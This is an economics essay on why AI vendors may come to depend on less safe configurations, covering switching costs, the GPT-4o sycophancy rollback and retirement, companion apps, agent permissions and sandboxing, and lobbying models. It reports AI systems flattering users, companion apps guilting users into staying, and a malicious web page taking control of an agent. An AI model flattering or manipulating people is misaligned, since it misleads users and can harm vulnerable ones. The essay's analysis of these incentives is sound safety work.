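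The vendor also has a less obvious motive to make its product safer, because a safer product gives the customer less reason to monitor, which further reduces the vendor's expected penalties. This motive accounts for a little under half of the improvement between s = 9 and s = 1. The rest comes from the greater chance that evidence of a fault will exist.

Burnat and Davidson call their numbers illustrative, and their model has only one vendor. Customers in the model buy whenever the product meets a fixed standard of auditability, regardless of how much the vendor has spent on reducing risk. If real customers reject unsafe products, easier switching should help more than the model predicts.

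### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) starts from a similar supply chain and reaches a more hopeful result. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency may be fined or its reputation damaged, while the provider loses nothing directly. But a safer model is worth more to the agencies, and when they bargain over the fee, the provider gets a share of the extra value.

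Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. An agency that reduces its accident costs can also take business from its rivals, which helps the agency but does little for the industry. Under Tsoy's formulas, a given cut in costs is worth 3.7 times as much to the agency as to the industry when there are five agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1).

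The provider spends more on safety when it has more customers, since one round of safety training benefits them all, but it can spend less when a fixed number of customers compete more closely. Many providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. This fee raises the cost of each sale, which close rivals can least afford, so the provider can recover less of what it spends on safety. Suppose the usefulness of the provider's safety data grows with the square root of its amount, and the agencies also do some safety training of their own. With five agencies, increasing similarity from 0.2 to 0.8 then nearly halves the data the provider collects.

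The provider also tends to spend too little on safety, because it pays for all of the work and captures only part of the value. In the same square-root example, with a flat subscription fee and equal bargaining power, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit.

More spending by the provider doesn't immediately make the chatbots safer either, because the agencies cut their own safety work by enough to offset it exactly. Safety rises only when the provider's contribution alone exceeds the level the agencies would have reached without it.

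Tsoy also considers a market with several providers where switching is somewhat difficult. An agency with a good alternative can negotiate a lower fee, but safety spending stays the same. In this model, switching costs therefore affect how the firms divide the money but not safety. Burnat and Davidson make different assumptions, so for them switching costs are a cause of harm.

| | *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* | Tsoy |
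|---|---|---|
| What the provider gains from a safer product | Smaller expected penalties | Higher fees |
| What customers act on | Evidence of faults, which is costly to gather | Accident costs that fall predictably as safety data grows |
| Effect of higher switching costs | Less monitoring and less spending on safety | Higher fees and unchanged spending on safety |

Tsoy's assumptions fit harms that are frequent and easy to trace. A travel agency, for example, can count complaints about bad advice, compare two models and pay more for the better one. Burnat and Davidson's assumptions seem closer to the case of someone abusing an agent's standing access. Such abuse is rarer and may leave little trace, so a customer would struggle to tell which vendor had reduced the risk.

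Firms in both models have no reason to prevent harm to outsiders unless fines or lawsuits make the firms pay for it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and focuses on errors that become steadily rarer with more safety training.

### How often customers change suppliers

Many people use several AI products at once. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which 82 per cent of 170 active users had two or more chat assistants, and 53 per cent had three or more. The respondents were more technically minded than the general public. Having a second assistant shows that trying one is easy, but not that anyone has given up the first.

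*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most firms sent most of their requests to a single model. It used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. The leading models changed often, and the share of firms using more than one model grew over time, but firms' use of additional models looks more like experimentation than lasting reliance on several.

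Customers adopt new models quickly. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. Usage of each new model jumped, then levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, while rival models such as DeepSeek and GPT-4o showed no obvious change. Two Google releases seemed to add new usage without drawing it from other models. Most of the uptake therefore came from upgrades or new usage, and little came from customers switching companies.

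The OpenRouter data leave out companies' own apps, such as ChatGPT, and contain an unusually large amount of programming and role-play. Other events in the same weeks may also have affected usage. But *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey that suggests a similar pattern in large organisations. Over a year, 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed model providers, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

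Market shares can shift a great deal while few customers leave. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. Organisations mostly added suppliers, and in a growing market new spending can go to different suppliers from existing spending.

An even larger shift occurred on OpenRouter in 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent of its traffic in January to 23 per cent in July. But usage of those models nearly tripled over the same six months, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while usage of all other models rose from about 2.9 to 44.8 trillion. These totals can't show how many customers moved existing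 work and how many began new work on a cheaper model.

Some customers do move existing work if the savings are large enough. Taboga cites Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But he also cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025, in which closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens at six times the average price of open ones, although open models reached about 90 per cent of their performance. Taboga argues that customers were paying for reliability and integration, and to avoid the work of migrating. Some may also have needed the last 10 per cent of performance, so not all of the price difference can be counted as a switching cost.

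Researchers disagree about how strongly price affects usage. *State of AI* (2026), a study based on OpenRouter's own data, found almost no relation between the two across models. This result is hard to interpret because more expensive models are often better. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10 per cent price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10 per cent in the short run. Neither result shows how many customers would switch for better safety.

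### A new supplier with the same permissions

A company can also change supplier without changing its configuration. The language model in an agent only proposes what to do. A surrounding program, often called a harness, gives the model documents to read, stores the credentials and carries out the actions. If the company switches to another supplier's model, the harness can keep the same permanent access to the mailbox.

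Taboga lists what makes leaving a supplier costly. Chat histories don't transfer easily. Companies have built agents such as Claude Code into their software-testing systems and given them permissions there. They have also set up credentials for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, and tuned their prompts and test suites to a particular model. A company that wants to switch cheaply will try to carry over as much of this as it can, including the access rights.

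Existing set-ups also limit which suppliers a customer will consider. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats support for the right protocol as a condition suppliers must meet before their price or speed matters. If a safer agent needs a different protocol, the customer may rule it out before comparing it with others.

In software development, a firm's instructions to its AI agents may last longer than the code the agents write. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes a way of working in which specifications, tests and company policies guide AI agents as they repeatedly generate and revise code. A firm has good reason to keep those files when it replaces the model. If one of them permits changes without human approval, the new model will work under the same permission. Staff may also keep their habits. Someone who has stopped checking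 an agent's payments has no particular reason to start again just because a different company now supplies the model.

Common protocols give customers leverage over a vendor's faults by making it easier to switch, which should strengthen the customer's threat to leave in Burnat and Davidson's model. But they also make it easier to keep the rest of the setup, so a customer can replace the AI model without ever reconsidering its permissions. The customer set those permissions itself, so easier switching can't fix them.

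Usage data can't show which effect is larger, because an agent with permanent access and an agent with temporary access may process the same number of tokens. To find out, researchers would have to follow a group of companies through a change of supplier and compare their agents' permissions before and after.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026; Sukwoong Choi, not the Choi of the release-timing model) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In the survey, 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed, and only 22 per cent applied their access rules consistently. Customers control these permissions, so in principle many of these organisations could narrow the access without changing supplier.

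Choi's own model suggests that their reasons for doing so get stronger as AI improves. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. If it chooses its security spending well, and λa is greater than 1, its best level of deployment works out as

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λa),

where θ is the capability of the AI, μ the organisation's readiness to use it, λ the severity of a break-in and a the amount of access the AI has. The firm's profit is α²/2. Choi assumes that under weak controls access grows in step with capability, so that a = θ.

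If λ = 2, μ = 2 and capability doubles from 1 to 2, the firm under weak controls reduces its deployment from 1.17 to 1, and its profit falls from 0.69 to 0.5. The better AI lowers profit because a break-in would do more damage. If the firm instead keeps access at its old level, deployment rises to 2.17 and profit to 2.36.

This calculation relies on a link between capability and access that Choi presents as an assumption about some organisations. It leaves out the cost of tightening the controls and counts only the firm's own losses. Where those losses are large, though, customers have a growing incentive to narrow their agents' access, even if they never change supplier.

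## How a firm's revenue comes to rest on a less safe configuration

Narrowing an agent's access may benefit customers, but it reduces revenue for a vendor that charges for unattended tasks, like the invented one. Testing premise 3, that firms come to depend on the configuration they sell, requires a measure of that dependence.

### What a firm would lose

A firm's dependence on a configuration is the profit it would lose by moving to the safer alternative, after it has adapted:

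D = profit from keeping the configuration − profit from switching.

Adapting includes redesigning the product, changing prices and winning back whatever customers the firm can. If D is negative, the firm would make more money by becoming safer.

Suppose the vendor makes $30 million a year in profit from agents with standing access. Moving to temporary credentials would cost it $10 million in engineering. Before that cost, its profit would fall to $12 million in the first year, while overnight jobs fail and staff learn the new system, then recover to $26 million a year as the vendor finds other things to charge for. Over five years it would make $150 million by staying and $106 million by moving, so D is $44 million. Assuming that the first year's $18 million drop in profit lasted all five years would put D at $100 million.

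The $44 million has three sources. Some customers prefer standing access and pay less without it, which costs the vendor $4 million a year, or $20 million in total. Another $14 million is the extra loss in the first year, when the vendor's skills and its customers' routines don't yet fit the new product. The remaining $10 million is the cost of the engineering. The total doesn't include the vendor's sunk investment in the old system, which matters only because that system keeps running at little further cost.

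Internal targets and promises to investors can make a firm resist a change even when D is small. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of unattended tasks will oppose a change that reduces that number, regardless of its effect on profit. If the vendor has to raise money during the bad first year, investors may not wait for the recovery.

Pressure for growth can also make a firm dependent on a feature it did not start with. In *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, O'Reilly (2024) argues that risks of this kind can generally be known in advance because they follow from how a company makes its money. His example is Amazon, whose search results first served shoppers and later gave more and more room to advertisements. He and his colleagues found that the most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17 per cent more expensive and ranked 33 per cent lower by Amazon's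 own algorithms. In late 2023 Amazon's advertising sales were growing by 27 per cent a year and its online sales by 9 per cent, so removing the advertisements would have cost it more each year. Amazon replied that the research drew overstated conclusions from limited data. An AI company could come to depend on a risky feature in the same way, although overpriced products are not themselves a safety problem.

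### Why a newcomer has more to gain

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a related effect, which economists call the *replacement effect*, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from its product, and a better product that would replace it would earn $120 million. A newcomer who launched the better product would gain the full $120 million, but the monopolist would gain only $20 million because it would lose the revenue from its present product. If development costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the newcomer goes ahead.

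Now suppose the new product is safer but would earn only $90 million. A newcomer who could capture the market would still make $40 million a year after development costs. The monopolist would be $60 million worse off, which is its D for one year.

Arrow assumed that the monopolist faces no threat of entry. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that this threat can reverse his result. In the example of the product that earns $120 million, suppose a launch by the newcomer would cut the monopolist's profit to $40 million and earn the newcomer $50 million. The monopolist would gain $80 million by launching first, because it would earn $120 million instead of $40 million, so it has more reason to develop the product than the newcomer does.

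The leading AI companies have strong rivals, so the replacement effect is a poor reason to expect them to withhold a safer product that customers want. But if customers don't want it, rivals probably won't launch it either, so competition won't push the incumbent to do so.

### GPT-4o and the users who liked agreement

GPT-4o, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024, shows what can happen when many customers prefer the riskier behaviour. The model was prone to *sycophancy*, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The less safe configuration here is the training practice that encouraged this. According to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates of the model on the users' preferences. A safer practice would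 be to give those preferences less weight, test each version for sycophancy and withhold any that fails.

People seem to like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants who talked to a sycophantic model about a personal conflict trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often, so some of the harm may fall on people who never used the model.

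OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the updated model felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cite four employees who said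 that users of the winning version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, and that by then the company was using the rate of return as an important measure of success. They also report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the safer practice was already known.

Outside the trial, many users found the flattery absurd. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

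The rollback was only partial. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have considered too sycophantic, since he complained on X about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An AI update combines many changes, so a company that withdraws an update for safety may lose unrelated improvements until it can separate them from the unsafe changes. That loss is part of D, although it should shrink with time.

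OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. The new model flattered users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises, but still weak at responding to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

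Some users wanted the old model back at once. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others had practical complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business", and paying customers who objected to losing their choice of tools. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted tens of thousands of posts from the Keep4o campaign. The largest group, about 30 per cent, concerned people's experiences with the model and their trust in OpenAI.

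Altman relented within a day, promising on 8 August to restore GPT-4o for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). The plans that regained it included Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $200 a month (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). Free users had to stay with GPT-5. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer within about a week of its release.

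In late October, Altman said in a public question session that GPT-4o was harming some users, but promised that paying adults would keep access to it for the time being. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could keep using the model in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The page also says that the model remained available through the API, so other companies could still build it into their products. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says that API access ended in February, but OpenAI's pages contradict this.

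### What GPT-4o was worth to OpenAI

People inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to the report in To Vima. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) also report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that training on user feedback "significantly boosted engagement" on internal dashboards. These accounts support a link between the training practice and use, but they don't separate its effect from everything else that made ChatGPT grow.

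More use doesn't always bring more profit. A free user who talks to ChatGPT for hours takes up OpenAI's computing power and pays nothing. The company gains if that user later subscribes, or if a larger audience impresses investors. So daily use is at best an indirect measure of D.

The effect of removing GPT-4o in August 2025 is even less clear. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but gives no totals. Altman said that ChatGPT was reaching a new high of users every day and that API traffic had doubled in 48 hours, according to OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. But GPT-5 had just launched, so these figures can't show the effect of removing GPT-4o.

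GPT-4o's final retirement allows a rough estimate of the revenue at stake. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, while *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* (Sources) puts it at roughly 800,000 by applying the percentage to weekly users. If each paid $20 a month and all of them cancelled, OpenAI would lose between $24 million and $192 million a year. Some paid more, but many presumably stayed, and OpenAI no longer had to run GPT-4o for them. The 0.1 per cent also understates how many people liked the model, since only paying users could choose it and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat.

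By April 2026 OpenAI had missed several of its own targets for sales and new users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The report links the missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and business markets, not to the loss of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's dependence on GPT-4o probably fell between August and February. The company said it had used the complaints to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Most users had stopped using GPT-4o by the time OpenAI removed it again. Adaptation reduced D, but it took six months, during which paying users could still choose a model that OpenAI's chief executive considered harmful to some of them.

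GPT-4o was not locked in. Some people also dispute that GPT-5 was similarly useful, as the first test for lock-in requires. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says that GPT-4o talked him out of suicide, and others relied on it for creative work. Still, the tests by psychiatrists and the MIT laboratory are better evidence about safety than users' testimonials, which can't come from the people who were harmed most.

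The training practice may outlast the model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and he circulated goals that included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now get the benefits. He may be right, because a company can use people's ratings and still screen out sycophancy. If so, OpenAI made a source of engagement safer and no longer uses the configuration that caused the trouble.

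### Companion apps

The makers of companion apps sell an artificial friend or partner, so attachment is much of what their customers pay for. Replika, an early companion app, ran on a language model from OpenAI, and its use boomed during the pandemic. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to keep supplying the app. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025, OpenAI was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

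Engagement tactics offer a clearer comparison than attachment in general, because an app can provide company without pressing people to stay. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In about four out of ten, the companion replied manipulatively, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies led to up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

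The safer alternative is to let people leave. One of the six apps, Flourish, already did so, which suggests that manipulation isn't technically necessary. How much harm the change would prevent is less certain. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

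An app that let people leave would lose some minutes of use but might not lose profit. De Freitas and his colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. If users pay by subscription, the firm loses more money when a customer quits than when a conversation ends ten minutes sooner. An app that sells advertising depends more directly on minutes of use, much like a social media feed that ranks posts by engagement.

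Companies have given up some users. After families sued it over harm to teenagers, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. OpenAI has introduced software that estimates whether a user is under 18, and since January 2026 California has required companion apps to remind users they know to be minors to take regular breaks. Restrictions like these protect the most vulnerable group, cost the firm fairly little, and leave the product largely unchanged for adults, who probably provide most of the revenue.

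### Agents that stop asking

Approval settings are closer to the invented vendor's business. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks before it changes files or runs commands that could do damage, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users automatically approved all actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some had evidently stopped checking each step in advance and were watching for mistakes instead.

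If an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and each answer takes ten seconds, its user spends about 17 minutes a day answering. The agent loses more time than that because it sits idle whenever its user is at lunch or asleep. A vendor that charges by usage also loses revenue during those hours.

Having the agent ask permission for every action isn't a very safe alternative, because people who see 100 requests a day soon approve them without reading them. A better alternative is a *sandbox*, which confines the agent to certain folders and network addresses and lets it work freely inside them. In October 2025 Anthropic said that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in its own internal use. In the example, a cut of that size would leave 16 requests a day, which take less than three minutes to answer.

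If a malicious web page takes control of a sandboxed agent, the agent still can't send files to an address outside the permitted list, provided the sandbox has no holes. This is a good reason to think a sandboxed agent is safer than one with automatic approval and full access. However, the 84 per cent figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show whether sandboxed agents have fewer accidents.

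A vendor of programming agents, then, may lose little by restricting them beyond the cost of building and maintaining a good sandbox. An agent that pays invoices is harder to confine because it has to send money to outsiders. Its vendor could require approval for payments above a set limit, but some overnight jobs would still have to wait until morning. Usage figures for programming agents don't measure the revenue from those jobs.

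### When harm costs the firm more

Critics of premise 3 can reply that unsafe products lose customers and attract lawsuits, so firms come to depend on being safe. The formula allows for this. If standing access would bring the invented vendor more than $44 million in claims over the next five years (an average of $8.8 million a year), and switching would prevent them, D becomes negative and the vendor should switch for its own sake. Claims over past harm don't count, because the vendor will face them whether or not it switches.

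GPT-4o provides some support for this view. Mockery from users led OpenAI to withdraw the April 2025 update within days. In early February 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight suits over GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision to retire GPT-4o said OpenAI had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, and the plaintiffs' lawyers say their lawsuits forced the company to act. A few large verdicts could cost OpenAI more than it would earn from a year of subscriptions from the model's remaining users. Rivals can also use safety to attract customers. Anthropic's 2026 Super Bowl advertisements mocked sycophantic chatbots.

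But lawsuits are slow. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in August, months after the company had chosen its update partly based on users' reactions. A manager sees the rate at which users return within days, and may have moved to another job before a court decides anything. Users complain sooner than courts rule, but in this case some objected that the model flattered them too much, and others objected when OpenAI replaced it with a safer one.

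Both pressures also depend on someone connecting the harm to the product. The families in these cases could point to long written conversations as evidence. Leaks through an AI agent are harder to trace, so the invented vendor can expect few claims, and its D stays close to the full $44 million.

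## How profit becomes political influence

The invented vendor would lose $44 million over five years by giving up standing access. If a regulator proposed to ban standing access, the vendor could spend up to that sum to stop the ban and still come out ahead. Premise 4 is that firms can turn such a stake into influence over rules and standards.

The usual reason for expecting these firms to succeed comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A few people who each have a lot to lose organise more easily than many who each have a little to gain. Suppose a ban would cost five vendors $40 million each and save ten million outsiders $30 each. The outsiders' total gain of $300 million would exceed the vendors' total loss of $200 million. But each vendor can easily afford lobbyists, while an outsider who spends a weekend writing to legislators gives up more than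 $30 worth of time and would get the same benefit if other people wrote instead. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, concludes that anyone predicting a political outcome should pay more attention to the strength of the interest groups on each side than to opinion polls.

Olson's point explains how a rule can survive even though most people would be better off without it. Lock-in also requires that firms find it easier to keep a favourable rule than to obtain one from scratch.

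### Why an old rule should help its beneficiaries

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, point out that the standard story about interest groups doesn't explain why introducing a policy makes it more likely to exist later. In their example, farmers who are organised well enough to defend a subsidy were presumably organised well enough to obtain it. They would then have the subsidy today even if no earlier government had introduced it, so its earlier introduction can't be the reason it exists now. Likewise, if AI vendors could always buy a permissive rule, a government would gain nothing lasting by starting with a strict one.

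Coate and Morris answer their own objection by pointing to sunk investment. Firms spend money to benefit from a rule, and the rule is then worth more to them than it was before.

The model has two periods, one firm and two lines of business, which here can represent a safer and a less safe way of selling AI agents. In this invented example, the firm earns 10 per period in the safer line. In the less safe line, it earns 14 under a permissive rule and 7 without one. Switching lines costs 2. The public loses 10 if the firm operates in the less safe line under the permissive rule. The policymaker cares about society's total wealth, including the firm's profit, but will give up 2 units of it to gain 1 unit for himself. Before the second period, the firm can offer him a contribution in return for the permissive rule.

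Suppose the firm is in the safer line at that point. Under the permissive rule it would move and earn 12 after the moving cost, compared with 10 if it stayed, so it would pay at most 2 for the rule. The rule would reduce total wealth from 10 to 2, because the firm's 12 comes with a public loss of 10. The policymaker wants 4 to accept that drop of 8, which is more than the firm will pay.

If the firm is already in the less safe line, it earns 14 with the rule but only 8 without it, because it would have to pay 2 to move back. It would therefore pay up to 6 for the rule. Total wealth is 4 with the rule and 8 without it, so the policymaker now wants only 2.

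| Where the firm is before the second period | Most it would pay for the permissive rule | Least the policymaker would accept | Does the rule pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer line | 2 | 4 | No |
| Less safe line | 6 | 2 | Yes |

The firm's tastes and the policymaker's honesty are the same in both rows. Only the firm's past differs. In symbols, let g be the extra profit from the less safe line under the permissive rule (4 in the example), s the moving cost, C the public's loss and γ the amount of public wealth that the policymaker will trade for 1 unit of his own. The permissive rule passes if

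g − s > (C − g + s)/γ for a firm in the safer line,

g + s > (C − g − s)/γ for a firm in the less safe line.

If s is zero, the two conditions are identical and history doesn't matter, but lobbying can still succeed. With no moving cost, the firm in the example would pay 4 and the policymaker would want 3, so the firm would get its rule wherever it started. If the policymaker valued public wealth as highly as his own, he would want 6 and the firm would fail wherever it started.

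An early permissive rule can therefore give firms a reason to lobby for it later. If the rule is permissive in the first period, a firm that starts in the safer line earns 20 over the two periods by staying and 24 by moving, after paying for the move and the later contribution. If the rule is strict, moving would earn it only 17, so the firm stays and never lobbies successfully.

A firm that starts in the less safe line is harder to shift. Under a strict rule in the first period, it would earn 18 in total by moving to the safer line. If it stays in the less safe line, it earns 7 in the first period, then contributes 2 to restore the permissive rule and earns 14, for a total of 19, so it waits. If the policymaker would give up only 1.2 units of public wealth for 1 of his own, the contribution would rise to about 3.3, waiting would bring about 17.7, and the firm would move permanently. Whether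 a temporary strict rule has a lasting effect can thus depend on how much the firm expects to pay to reverse it.

The vendor's $44 million has two parts under Coate and Morris's reasoning. Customers' preference for standing access accounts for $20 million, which a vendor that had never sold such agents could also hope to earn. The other $24 million consists of engineering costs and first-year disruption, which only an established vendor would bear. A newcomer would also have to pay to build the product before it could profit from a permissive rule. An established vendor therefore has more reason to fight for such a rule, but $20 million of its stake doesn't depend on having sold these agents before.

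### What could break the persistence

The model assumes that nobody lobbies for the public. Coate and Morris say their theory depends critically on this assumption, which they take from Olson. In the example, the public loses 10 under the permissive rule and the firm would pay at most 6 to get it, so an organised public could outbid the firm.

Firms can also fail to organise. Suppose ten firms share the stake of the firm in the less safe line, so each would pay up to 0.6 for a rule that costs 2 in total. All ten may keep their money, because one firm's 0.6 achieves nothing if nobody else contributes. They could equally well settle on paying 0.2 each and get the rule. Two firms that would each pay up to 3 don't face this uncertainty, because either would rather pay the whole 2 alone than lose the rule. Olson's point therefore applies to the firms themselves, and an industry with two large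 vendors is a more reliable lobby than one with ten small ones, even if the total money at stake is the same.

Voters might also respond to a bad rule by electing politicians who are harder to buy. Coate and Morris assume that they don't, and acknowledge that such a response could overturn their result. They defend the assumption by arguing that citizens would want the most honest politicians available anyway, so a bad rule gives them no new reason to look for honest ones.

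A rule can also persist for reasons other than sunk investment. People may fight harder to keep something they regard as theirs than they did to get it. Once a rule is in place, its beneficiaries can also see who else benefits, which makes it easier for them to organise. Coate and Morris mention both reasons but prefer their own mechanism because it predicts that rules should last longer where firms have sunk more money in response to them. Researchers could test this on AI by comparing industries or countries, but nobody appears to have done so.

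### A regulator in a race

Callander, a political economist at Stanford, argues that by the time a government learns how best to regulate AI, the industry may be too politically strong for the government to do so. A government can impose the best rule for an established technology before the industry gains political strength. But it doesn't yet know the best rule for AI, and much of what it needs to learn, particularly about effects on society, becomes clear only as people use the technology. Wider use also makes the industry richer and politically stronger.

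But market success doesn't translate directly into political strength. Callander lists four things that help an interest group deliver votes: many people who depend on it, public sympathy for its message, money, and supporters in places that matter under the electoral system. A company that earns billions with a few thousand employees in one city has plenty of money but may be weak in the other three.

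Callander also explains how politics could preserve a particular technology, not just the firms that sell it. The first companies in the market are also the first to build political connections. If a later entrant threatens to overtake them with a different technology, they can lobby for standards that favour their own approach. The entrant foresees this and stays close to the established approach, so that they can't use a standard against it.

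Suppose a start-up has designed an agent that runs on temporary credentials. Its investors worry that established vendors will persuade a government buyer to require agents that never pause for renewed permission. The start-up therefore builds an agent with standing access, like those already on the market, and competes on price. The vendors never have to lobby, so lobbying records would show no trace of the safer product.

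This makes Callander's argument hard to test. The start-up might have copied the leaders anyway, because customers liked standing access or because more connectors were available for it. Callander offers no data on how often fear of politics is the reason firms copy the leaders, and he describes his account of how the race will develop as speculation. If he is right, though, this kind of lock-in has no benefit for society, unlike the kind in which engineers stay with a design because they have learned to build it well.

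### Why the leader's advantage has a limit

In the model Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) present in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, profit buys political protection and protection brings more profit, but this feedback increases the leading firm's power only up to a point.

Two firms compete, and a self-interested policymaker can shut one out by setting a minimum technical standard that only the leader meets. The leader then pays the policymaker a fixed share of the protection's value, which is its profit as a monopolist minus its profit in competition.

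Protection from a weaker rival is worth less to the leader once the leader is far enough ahead. Suppose the market price is 12 minus the total quantity sold, and the weaker firm's cost per unit is 6. If the leader's cost is 4, it earns 11.11 in competition and 16 alone, so protection is worth 4.89. If the leader cuts its cost to 1, it earns 28.44 in competition and 30.25 alone, so protection is worth 1.81. If its cost is zero, the weaker firm can't sell anything and the leader has no reason to pay for protection.

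The policymaker therefore wants a leader who is ahead but still needs help. Once the gap passes a certain size, the policymaker stops protecting the leader, hoping the weaker firm will catch up. The leader anticipates this and stops improving its technology just before the gap gets that large. Callander and colleagues call this a *reverse Arrow effect*, because Arrow expected competition to encourage investment, and here the threat of more competition discourages it. The market settles with a protected monopolist whose technology has stopped advancing, and which invests at most as much as it would if protection were guaranteed, and usually less.

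So customers gain little from the limit on political power. In this model, better technology means only a lower cost of production, but if a safer design needed the same investment, the leader would presumably stop short of that too. The result also depends on the weaker firm waiting to return. If firms give up permanently after being shut out for long enough, the leader eventually resumes investing and dominates without any protection, and a later observer might think it had won purely on merit.

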